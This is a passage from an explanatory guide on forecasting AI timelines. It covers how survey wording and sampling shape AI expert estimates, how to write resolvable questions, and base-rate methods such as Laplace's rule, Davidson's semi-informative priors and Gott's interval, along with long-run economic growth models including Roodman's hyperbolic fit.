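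*Forecasting Transformative AI* notes that the 2016 survey left it unclear which form was more accurate, and later waves can't settle that until the event happens or fails to. One possible cause of the difference is that respondents who must name a year for 10%, 50% and 90% have no natural way to say "never", while those who must give probabilities can write 0% three times. Some respondents in the first group gave enormous numbers instead, and their mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was over 450,000 years. But typical respondents' answers also differ between the forms, so a few sceptics can't fully explain the difference. Respondents may also treat the numbers in the question as hints about what answer is reasonable.

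The gap between the two forms is 17 years, which is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement was still real, because AI Impacts used both forms each time, and the 34-year answer from 2023 is still shorter than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022. A forecaster therefore learns more from comparing waves with identical wording than from any single date. She should also ask in both forms and report the results separately, since an average hides how much the answer depends on the form.

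### Who answered

Critics of the surveys mostly object to the people surveyed. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. The researchers also disagree widely. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that almost every combination of a date and a probability is endorsed by someone. Most of the researchers must therefore be far off, though their average could still be good.

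A low response rate is a problem if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. She cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but would predict about 10% for invitation lists of over 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. The 10% rate from December 2024 is also ordinary by this standard, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample.

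Her stronger evidence concerns who took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents about $50, so people with no particular interest in AI risk also had a reason to reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how far that group could have moved the median. Few people dropped out, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Respondents most often skipped the question about how many years it would take to automate the occupation of AI researcher, but 90% still answered it.

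Much of her reply concerns the surveys' questions about human extinction. Two known biases matter more for the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as invitees overall, and they expect HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, both biases make the published dates too late. Neither is likely to shift the dates nearly as much as changing "task" to "occupation" does.

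### Who decides, and by what measure

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, writes tests into its questions. Its question on the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test with people trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach fixed scores on two published sets of problems. Anyone who can run the tests can check the answer, and forecasters don't have to guess how a future committee will interpret "general".

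The disadvantage of tests is that they go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the results to distinguish between them. A system may also pass every listed test and still be unable to do most jobs, or still fail the model car test, and only that one, long after it has transformed the economy. Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs last held in 2019. People can still imagine what would have won the medal, but in a hundred years they may not agree.

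A data series that is still being updated can also cause problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research organisation METR. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, and METR added a new model's result on 8 May, while the survey was still open. People who answered after that date may therefore have started from a different figure than those who answered earlier. Question writers should state the latest value and its date, keep a copy of the test, and name a replacement in case the publisher stops updating the series.

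The alternative is to let a later panel decide, as the institute does when it asks whether most of its experts will agree that AGI exists. Panelists can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, and they can still answer the question if any one benchmark falls out of use. But forecasters must then predict the panel's verdict as well as whether AGI will exist. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will exist by the deadline. She also thinks a panel would have a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it existed, and a 5% chance of wrongly announcing it if it did not. Her probability that the panel says yes should then be 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05, or about 65%.

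Readers easily lose this distinction. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a correction to one of the institute's reports, which had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. The experts had forecast that 23% of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. That forecast is compatible with almost any probability of rapid progress. If the experts were all certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to mistakenly call it rapid, their answer would still be 23%.

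Panels also need a threshold for how many members must agree. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, without specifying how wide. If a panel voted the same way today, the answer would be a clear no under a rule that requires half to agree, but yes under one that requires a fifth.

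Fixed tests are usually better for questions about the next few years, since the tests will probably still exist and nobody has to trust a panel. For questions about events a century away, a panel with written instructions and a numerical test to apply is better.

### Signs of a badly worded question

- Informed people disagree about whether the event has already happened.
- The wording leaves open whether a machine must be able to do something or people must be using it.
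- One trivial exception, such as a single surviving job, would change the answer.
- The event could come about for a reason that has nothing to do with the subject, as when working hours fall because people retire earlier.
- A near-synonym in the question changes people's answers by decades.
- After a war or a ban on research, judges would not know whether to answer no or cancel the question.
- The answer depends on one benchmark, agency or prize, and the question names no substitute.
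- The judges would need information that nobody is going to keep.

### A worked example

"Machines will do all human work within a century" has most of these faults, starting with the verb. "Will do" suggests deployment, but people in a rich society might keep working because they like it or because the law requires a human. A forecaster who cares about what machines are capable of should ask whether they *can* do the work.

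"All" should become a percentage, such as 99%, so that a handful of odd jobs can't determine the answer. "Human work" needs a fixed list, since people will invent new jobs and drop old ones over the century. An archived 2026 copy of the US Labor Department's O*NET database, which describes the tasks in about 900 occupations, would work. It covers only American work, which is a real drawback, but there is no comparable list for the whole world.

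Nobody can test machines on every task, so the judges should draw 1,000 tasks at random after the deadline, giving more weight to occupations that employed more people in 2026. They answer yes if machines fail at ten or fewer. Machines that could do only 98% of the work would pass about once in a hundred draws, while machines that could do 99.5% would nearly always pass. Drawing the tasks after the deadline also prevents anyone from preparing machines for only those tasks.

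AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, but leaves them to decide which work that is. Judges a century from now may decide differently, so the forecaster should attach a list of exempt tasks, such as serving on a jury. If the judges draw a task on the list, they replace it with another.

A forecaster must also decide whether the question should assume that no catastrophe interrupts science. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of a yes if science continues undisturbed and a 10% chance if a catastrophe interrupts it, and she puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 15%. With AI Impacts' assumption that science continues without "major" disruption, her forecast is 60%. Without it, her forecast is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 52.5%. The version without the assumption is easier to judge, because nobody has to decide which disruptions were "major",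 and it is the one a government needs when planning pensions.

Finally, the question needs judges who will exist. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, dates from 1660 and is a better bet than any present AI organisation. The result might read:

> By 31 December 2126, will machines be able to do at least 99% of the work that people in the United States did for pay in 2026, without human help, at least as well as a typical qualified worker and for less than such a worker would charge? Judges appointed by the Royal Society, or by the US National Academy of Sciences if the Royal Society no longer exists, will draw 1,000 tasks from the archived 2026 list, replacing any exempt ones. They will answer yes if machines fail at ten or fewer, and no otherwise, whatever the reason. If neither academy exists, the question is void.

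The last sentence makes the forecast conditional on an academy surviving, which matters to anyone who thinks a general collapse is likely. The judges will still have some discretion in assessing quality and cost. Forecasters can answer the same question for 2051 and 2076 by changing only the date, and many of them will live to see the 2051 question resolved.

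## Starting from a base rate

Once a forecaster has worded her question for 2126, she needs a starting probability. For some events, she can get one by counting past cases. About 12% of the candidates in Tetlock's study became nuclear powers within 25 years, so 12% is a reasonable first guess for a similar list today. Nobody has ever built AGI, so the same method gives zero, as it would have for powered flight in 1902, the year before the first powered flight.

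### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance p on every trial, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset.

The same assumptions work for an event that has failed to happen on every trial so far. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all fail, given that n have failed already:

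(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

With m = 1, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each calendar year from 1956 to 2025 counts as one failed attempt at AGI, n is 70. The chance of no AGI in the next 50 years is then 71/121, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that it arrives.

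The trouble with this figure becomes clear if one applies the rule in 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, argues that the excessive optimism of 1956 carries over into the estimates for later years. With Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. But people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The early estimates also depend on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 99%. (After 70 years this hardly matters, and counting months gives 42% for the next 50 years instead of 41%.)

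Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/k, which is how likely she would have thought success in the first year before anyone had tried. She does this by giving small values of p more weight than large ones, in proportion to (1 − p)^(k − 2). The same averaging as before then gives the chance of no success in the next m trials as:

(k − 1 + n) / (k − 1 + n + m)

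Laplace's rule is the case k = 2. Choosing k = 300 instead has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure to the real ones. A forecaster who picks k gives the project an even chance of success within its first k − 1 trials. The table applies the formula to AI research, with n = 70.

| First-trial probability | AGI in the next 50 years | AGI in the next 100 years | Years from now to an even chance |
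|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 41% | 58% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 30% | 46% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 23% | 37% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 12% | 21% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 4% | 9% | 1,069 |

Under the formula, 70 years of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence that it is far off, though people often say it must be for that reason. If someone started with a 1/300 chance per year, those failures lower it only to 1/370. Someone who now gives AGI a 4% chance in the next 50 years must have started near 1/1000 per year, which means thinking in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. Her doubt comes from that initial belief, so she needs an argument for it.

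The formula also determines how fast a forecaster learns from failure. In the more general version, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(k + n/v), where a smaller v means faster learning and the table uses v = 1. If her estimate starts at 1/100 and she then sees 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 with v = 1. With v = 0.1 it falls to 1/1100, which seems too much, and with v = 10 it falls only to 1/110, which seems too little. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1. The choice within that range matters little for the next decade or two but a lot further out. With a starting chance of 1/100, changing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers his estimate for 2100 from 33% to 23%. With a starting chance of 1/300, the same change raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years from 3% to 12%.

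### Choosing the reference class

The estimate depends mainly on k, so a forecaster has to justify the value of k they choose. Davidson does this by comparing AGI with four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble it in some respect.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
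| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | He assumes ten, and expects fewer than 0.5 successes in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | He assumes two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 open ones each year | About 1/170 | Least |

He settles on 1/300, "perhaps higher", with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

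The class most like AGI has some of the worst data. Its 11 examples are all successes, so their median of 75 years leaves out fields where researchers tried and gave up. In his cautious estimate, Davidson allows for this by putting the chance of success within a century at only 25%, but the size of that correction is a guess. The conjectures have the best data, since AI Impacts collected them without selecting for difficulty, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

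Unlike the others, the second class is a check on the method. Suppose a forecaster applied Laplace's rule to ten technologies as important as AGI, each of which people had tried and failed to develop for 70 years. She would expect about four of them to be developed within the next 50 years. If that seems absurdly many, her k is too small.

Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes. One was the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, as with computers (from Babbage to Turing) and flight (from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). Davidson does not calculate a first-trial probability for this class, but the examples allow a rough estimate. Computers took about a century. If that is typical, k is about 100 and the chance of AGI in the next 50 years is 23%. Flight took more than 2,000 years, which makes k at least 2,000 and the chance about 2%. Two examples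 from the same class therefore give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

The calculations so far give 1960 the same weight as 2019, when 22,400 people published AI research. Davidson therefore also counts trials by research effort. Each trial is then a 1% increase in all the researcher-years already put into AI, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success, rapid growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in about two decades.

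To get a first-trial probability for the new unit, he assumes that his calendar-year estimates are right for a field growing at a typical rate. He takes that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort since 1930. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. At that rate, each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years of trials, which raises his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

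The same conversion works for the next 50 years. The 70 past failures become about 174, and the 50 years ahead become about 124 trials. With k = 300, this raises the chance of AGI from 12% to 21%. But that assumes 11% growth continues for another 50 years, which would multiply the number of researchers by more than 180. If growth falls to 4% after 2036, as Davidson assumes in his forecasts to 2100, the chance is about 15%. No steady growth rate can raise the chance above 42%, because faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future trials.

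When the number of researchers stops growing, each further 1% increase in total research takes longer than the one before, which gives the forecast a very long tail. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. This gives a 40% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years from 1956, and a 28% chance that it takes more than a million. If the calculation uses calendar years instead of research, the chance that it takes more than a million years is close to zero.

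His third unit is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He assumes that doubling all past research effort does as much for AI as doubling this computation five times. The estimate for 2036 is then 7% if the most expensive system by that date costs $100 million to train, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate for this unit is 15%, because he also gives weight to comparisons with the computation in brains and in evolution, and to a later start date.

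Research effort and computation have kept growing since 2021. Each increase that fails to produce AGI counts as another failed trial, but these failures add little to the long record. By Davidson's figures, the largest amount of computation grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. If it has grown another thousandfold since then without producing AGI, the chance of success per trial falls by only about 6% with k = 300.

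The growth in computation matters more for how quickly the remaining trials arrive. Davidson's $100 million case allowed for about a 2,000-fold increase in computation between 2020 and 2036, so a thousandfold increase would already have used up most of it. The spending assumption was out of date within about two years, since OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Anyone using the method now must replace these inputs and decide how long the growth can last. The estimate goes up if growth continues for decades. If money or electricity soon runs short, the recent surge will have added failed trials but few future ones, making the estimate lower than it would have been without the surge.

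### Results and objections

For his overall estimate, Davidson gives each of the three units a weight of 30% and puts the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights by how well each rule predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. If one rule had given that outcome a 50% chance and another 25%, the first would double its weight relative to the second. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs throughout give 1% and 5%, and aggressive ones give 18% and 35%. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left.

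Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, questioned its treatment of AI research as a series of trials with a constant chance of success. AGI needs many advances that build on one another, so it can't have been as likely in 1957 as in 1970, yet the formula makes it more likely in 1957. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the report, goes further and argues that the idea of a "first trial" is too unclear to have a sensible probability.

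Davidson replies with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the chance of AGI is very low in the early years and rises later. When he holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, his estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He also argues that a forecaster can drop the idea of trials and treat the formula as a probability distribution over how much effort AGI might take. Other reasonable distributions should then change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive.

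The change is small because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If she used Laplace's rule and knew that three independent achievements were missing, her estimate for 2036 would fall from 20% to 0.8%. Her estimate for 2120 would fall proportionally much less, from 61% to 22%, because a century leaves more time for all three. This objection is therefore weaker at horizons beyond fifty years than at short ones.

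Another objection is that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything people have long hoped for, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would differ, because no serious scientific field is working on either, people have been waiting much longer, and a forecaster should put far more weight on their being impossible. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it means the result depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment about the inputs. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with a related complaint about mathematical papers whose readers have to dig for the key assumptions.

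One reviewer objected to ending with a single probability, because an 8% chance based on guesses looks the same as one based on a thousand similar cases, and a cautious person might act differently on the two. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could list everything that matters, such as a government that turns against AI research or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Davidson accepts that his report probably leaves out such "unknown unknowns" and should count as one perspective among several. He says he used a single probability because he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that comparing other ways of deciding would require a list of possible actions and their payoffs.

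### Gott's interval

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. If someone observes it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that between 1/40 and 39/40 of its total duration has passed. The time remaining is then between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. AI research had gone 70 years without AGI by the end of 2025, so Gott's method gives a 95% chance that the wait will last between 1.8 and 2,730 more years.

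Few people would disagree with an interval that wide, but it is of little help in planning. Gott's argument also gives an even chance that the wait, already 70 years long, will last at least another 70. Laplace's rule gives 71, and the two methods agree more closely as the record gets longer. Both are flawed because they leave out what people knew about the difficulty of the task before it began. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. We should expect it to last much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

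The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. Many more people are asking about AGI now than in 1970. If their number kept doubling at a steady rate until AGI arrived, about half of all the people who ever asked would do so during the last doubling period. Most people using Gott's method would then overestimate the remaining wait. But the number of people asking could also rise and fall several times before anyone succeeds, so this is a reason to distrust the interval, not to adopt a shorter one.

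### What drives the answer

Gott's method and Laplace's rule both need a date when the waiting began, and the result from Laplace's rule changes a great deal with that date. If the count starts in 1956, the rule gives a 41% chance of AGI in the next 50 years. The chance rises to 65% if the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and falls to 12% if it starts in 1650, when philosophers were beginning to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols.

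With k = 300, the same three dates give 13%, 12% and 7%. The start date matters less because past failures change the estimate less when the first-trial probability is low. Someone might start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work. If every year counts equally, that gives less than 1%. But a year in ancient times produced far less new technology than a year does now, and when Davidson weights the years accordingly, the period before 1956 adds only about 140 to 220 trials. The chance over the next 50 years is then 8 or 9%.

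A forecaster should repeat her calculation with at least one other defensible start date and one other reference class. If a new start date changes the estimate severalfold, the estimate depends more on when she began counting than on what she knows about the event. If a new reference class changes it that much, as with computers and flight, she should report the whole range, because the average of 2% and 23% matches neither result.

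The method also leaves out most of what people know about AI. Its inputs are the effort so far and the fact that nobody has succeeded, so it would give the same probability if that effort had produced nothing better than chess programs. Davidson does this on purpose, to get a starting point before looking at the systems themselves. Leaving out this information makes the method a poor choice when someone can measure progress towards the goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip, or when the event has a deadline, as an election does. The method is also poor for forecasting the next few years if the event would have clear early signs. Settling Mars would take years of visible preparation, so a forecaster who sees none can disregard the formula and rule it out for now.

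For AGI, the evidence that a base rate leaves out makes a large difference. Davidson's central estimate for 2100 is 20%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give an 80% chance that most of them will agree by then that AGI exists. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Anyone who prefers the higher figure has to justify most of the difference with evidence about AI itself, such as what today's systems can do and how fast they are improving.

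## Extrapolating economic growth over a century

Unlike AGI, economic output has a long historical record. Economists have annual figures for dozens of countries back to 1900, and scholars have made rough estimates for the whole world back to 10,000 BC or earlier. Extending the trend of the last century implies that people in 2126 will be several times richer than today. But growth has sped up enormously over the whole record, and extending that trend gives infinite output within the lifetime of today's children. Nobody believes output will become infinite, but some people take the curve as a sign that something very large will happen this century, and AI is the most plausible cause.

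### What one percentage point does

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^100 times as large after a century. That is about 2.7 times at 1%, 7.2 times at 2% and 19 times at 3%. If a forecaster expects 3% growth and actual growth is 2%, her output forecast will be 1% too high after one year, 63% after 50 years and 165% after 100.

It also matters whether a growth rate is for total output or output per person. Total growth is roughly growth per person plus population growth. With 2% growth per person, the world economy grows by 3% a year if population grows by 1%, as it did around 2019, and by 2% if population stops growing.

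### Ranges for ordinary growth

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of economists with a statistical analysis of long-run trends. Its main estimate for world output per person is a median growth rate of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth within one standard deviation of the median, from 1.0% to 3.2% a year, would make people in 2100 between 2.4 and 17 times as rich as in 2010. Studies of climate damage had assumed much less uncertainty. The survey isn't independent of the historical record. Slides by Christensen (2015) show that the questionnaire included growth rates for 1900 to 2000, and respondents who had just seen those rates probably gave answers close to them.

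*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) estimates a model from the output per person of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. It first removes all fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, because recessions don't help forecast output in 2117. This leaves little data for the estimate, since each country's 118 annual figures are reduced to about 17 numbers.

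The model splits each country's output into a part shared by all countries and a part of its own. The shared part follows the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its growth rate can drift over the decades. A country's own part tends to return to a normal distance from the shared part, but so slowly that half of a gap can take 78 to 502 years to close. Even this weak pull prevents some absurd forecasts. Forecasts based only on each country's own history made South Korea more than six times as rich as the United States after a century.

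The model's forecast for world growth per person is 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, with a 67% chance that the rate is between 1.1% and 3.0%. The interval for a typical country's average growth is narrower at 100 years (2.2 points) than at 50 (2.7 points), because good and bad decades partly cancel out. But the remaining error compounds for longer, so the top of the 100-year interval implies nearly nine times as much output as the bottom, compared with nearly four times for the 50-year interval.

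The width of these intervals depends on how much the shared growth rate drifts from one era to the next, which the data hardly help to estimate. The researchers began with a prior, an assumption about the likely size of the drift made before looking at the data. Fitting the model to all 118 years of data left that estimate almost unchanged. Assuming less drift narrowed the interval and raised the median, while assuming more did the opposite.

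They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecasting from each date. In the forecasts from 1977, about half of the country-specific parts fell in the bottom quarter of the forecast range, so the model was too optimistic. It did reasonably well from the two later dates. However, the longest forecast was 40 years, and the test produced only six overlapping results for the shared part, which matters most for the world total.

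### Projections to 2300

The social cost of carbon needs a horizon almost three times as long as this. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert et al. (2021) describe how a project led by Resources for the Future (RFF), an American research institute, extended the model to 2300 and combined it with expert judgement:

1. The model generated 2,000 equally likely paths for output per person in every country.
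2. Ten economists, in interviews of about two hours, gave percentiles for output per person in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They also answered eleven questions whose answers the interviewers knew, and experts who did better on these counted for more.
3. The researchers left out one of the ten, whose answers allowed for the end of civilisation, and pooled the rest.
4. They dropped paths with extreme growth, such as averages below −1% or above 5% a year all the way to 2300.
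5. They changed the probabilities of the remaining paths to match a mixture of the model and the experts. The experts' share of the mixture rises from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, which makes it about 41% in 2100.
6. They combined these paths with separate projections of population, which have a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300 and a 90% interval from 2.8 to 20.5 billion.

Most of the economists expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. Their pooled answers gave a 98% probability that long-run growth would be between −0.6% and 4.4% a year. The last column of the table shows what these ranges mean if the growth rate holds for the whole period.

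| Source | Period | Range for annual growth per person | Final output per person, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, world | 2010 to 2100 | 1.0% to 3.2% (one standard deviation either side) | 2.4 to 17 |
| Müller and colleagues, world | 100 years from 2017 | 1.1% to 3.0% (67%) | 3 to 19 |
| Rennert et al., OECD | 2020 to 2300 | −0.6% to 4.4% (98%) | 0.2 to 170,000 |

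The RFF range is very wide, but it leaves out both outcomes that people worry about most. Dropping the expert who considered the end of civilisation makes the result conditional on civilisation surviving, which is reasonable for a government estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon. Rennert et al. argue that the extreme paths should be dropped because the model's structure, not the data, produced them, and because no country on record has averaged annual growth below −1% or above 3% for a century. These are good reasons to distrust those paths, but a method that excludes growth rates because no country has experienced them can't provide evidence that AI will never cause them.

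### Growth in jumps

Economic growth over the last century was unusually fast by historical standards. In a data series compiled by David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, world output in 10,000 BC was $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion and had doubled in 19 years. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

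Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats this history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. He started from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long and adjusted them for newer figures on prehistoric population. He found that the adjusted estimates fit three modes of growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In his account, all three existed two million years ago, but industry, the fastest-growing, started so small that nobody could have noticed it until recently.

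Hanson (2000), the later version of the paper, examines whether such a long history could justify the high share prices of the time. It finds weak support for another growth mode appearing within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. The support is weak because three modes provide only two transitions, and almost any pattern can fit two points. If Hanson is right, though, steady growth today is not evidence against a jump, because growth was also steady before the earlier jumps.

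### The formula that reaches infinity

The alternative is to treat the whole history as one smooth acceleration. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were at least half joking. As of October 2026, a few weeks before that date, population growth has fallen by half since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968.

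Their formula works for output too:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time the economy quadruples in size.

To find the date of infinity, collect the terms in y on one side and integrate from today's output, y₀:

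y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

As y grows without limit, the left side shrinks to zero. The right side reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Today's growth rate is g = s·y₀^B, so this simplifies to:

t = 1/(B·g)

With B = 0.5 and initial growth of 3% a year, output reaches infinity in about 67 years. With initial growth of 2%, it takes 100 years. The table compares the 3% case with an economy that keeps growing at 3%.

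| Years from now | Growth rate on the accelerating path | Output on the accelerating path (today = 1) | Output with steady 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 5.9% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

Halfway to the date when the accelerating economy is projected to become infinitely large, it is less than one and a half times as large as the steadily growing one. Nearly all of the divergence between them comes in the last ten years before that date.

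### Roodman's fit

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a version of this formula to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can change the later course of growth. With these shocks, one of the twenty simulated histories he plots takes off by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

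*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. These figures account for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for the chance that the formula itself is wrong.

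The fit looks excellent on a graph, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. It looks worse when Roodman fits the model only to data before a given date and then forecasts the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast from earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990, four observations in a row have been low relative to the forecasts. Over the past 50 years, the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily than the model predicts.

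For output to become infinite in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the formula with B = 0.55 implies that the economy must already be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. It actually grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Starting from that rate would move the date to about 2069. The conversion is rough, because Roodman's full model has terms that the simple formula lacks. The formula overestimates recent growth because it ties growth to the size of the economy, so it predicts very fast growth for a very large economy even after decades of slower growth.

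### Could AI restore the acceleration?

Growth might speed up as an economy gets larger, because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a drill. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would by itself double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples all four inputs, and output rises ninefold to 36.

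Standard growth models rule out this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology improves at a fixed rate however rich or poor the economy is, which keeps growth steady. Later models explain where technology comes from, but Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, points out that for steady growth they typically need innovations to benefit other producers by exactly the right amount, and that observations don't confirm this. For growth to stay steady in the formula above, B would have to be exactly zero.

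With B = 0.05 and initial growth of 3%, output would become infinite in 667 years, but in 100 years it would be 26 times today's, compared with 20 times under steady growth. Steady growth can therefore be a good approximation over a century, even if it is wrong in principle.

Any theory of acceleration must also explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that theories in which investment produces new technology can explain this if they include the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. Once richer parents began having fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people. If ideas also get harder to find as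 the easy ones run out, the number of researchers must keep growing just to keep growth steady.

Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at a roughly constant rate. This fits the story badly. The number of researchers grew much faster than the population, which could explain why growth held up. If so, growth will eventually have to slow, because researchers can't outnumber people.

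AI systems could replace the missing people. More output would pay for more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Davidson asks whether this could bring explosive growth by 2100. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which is fast enough to double it in less than three years.

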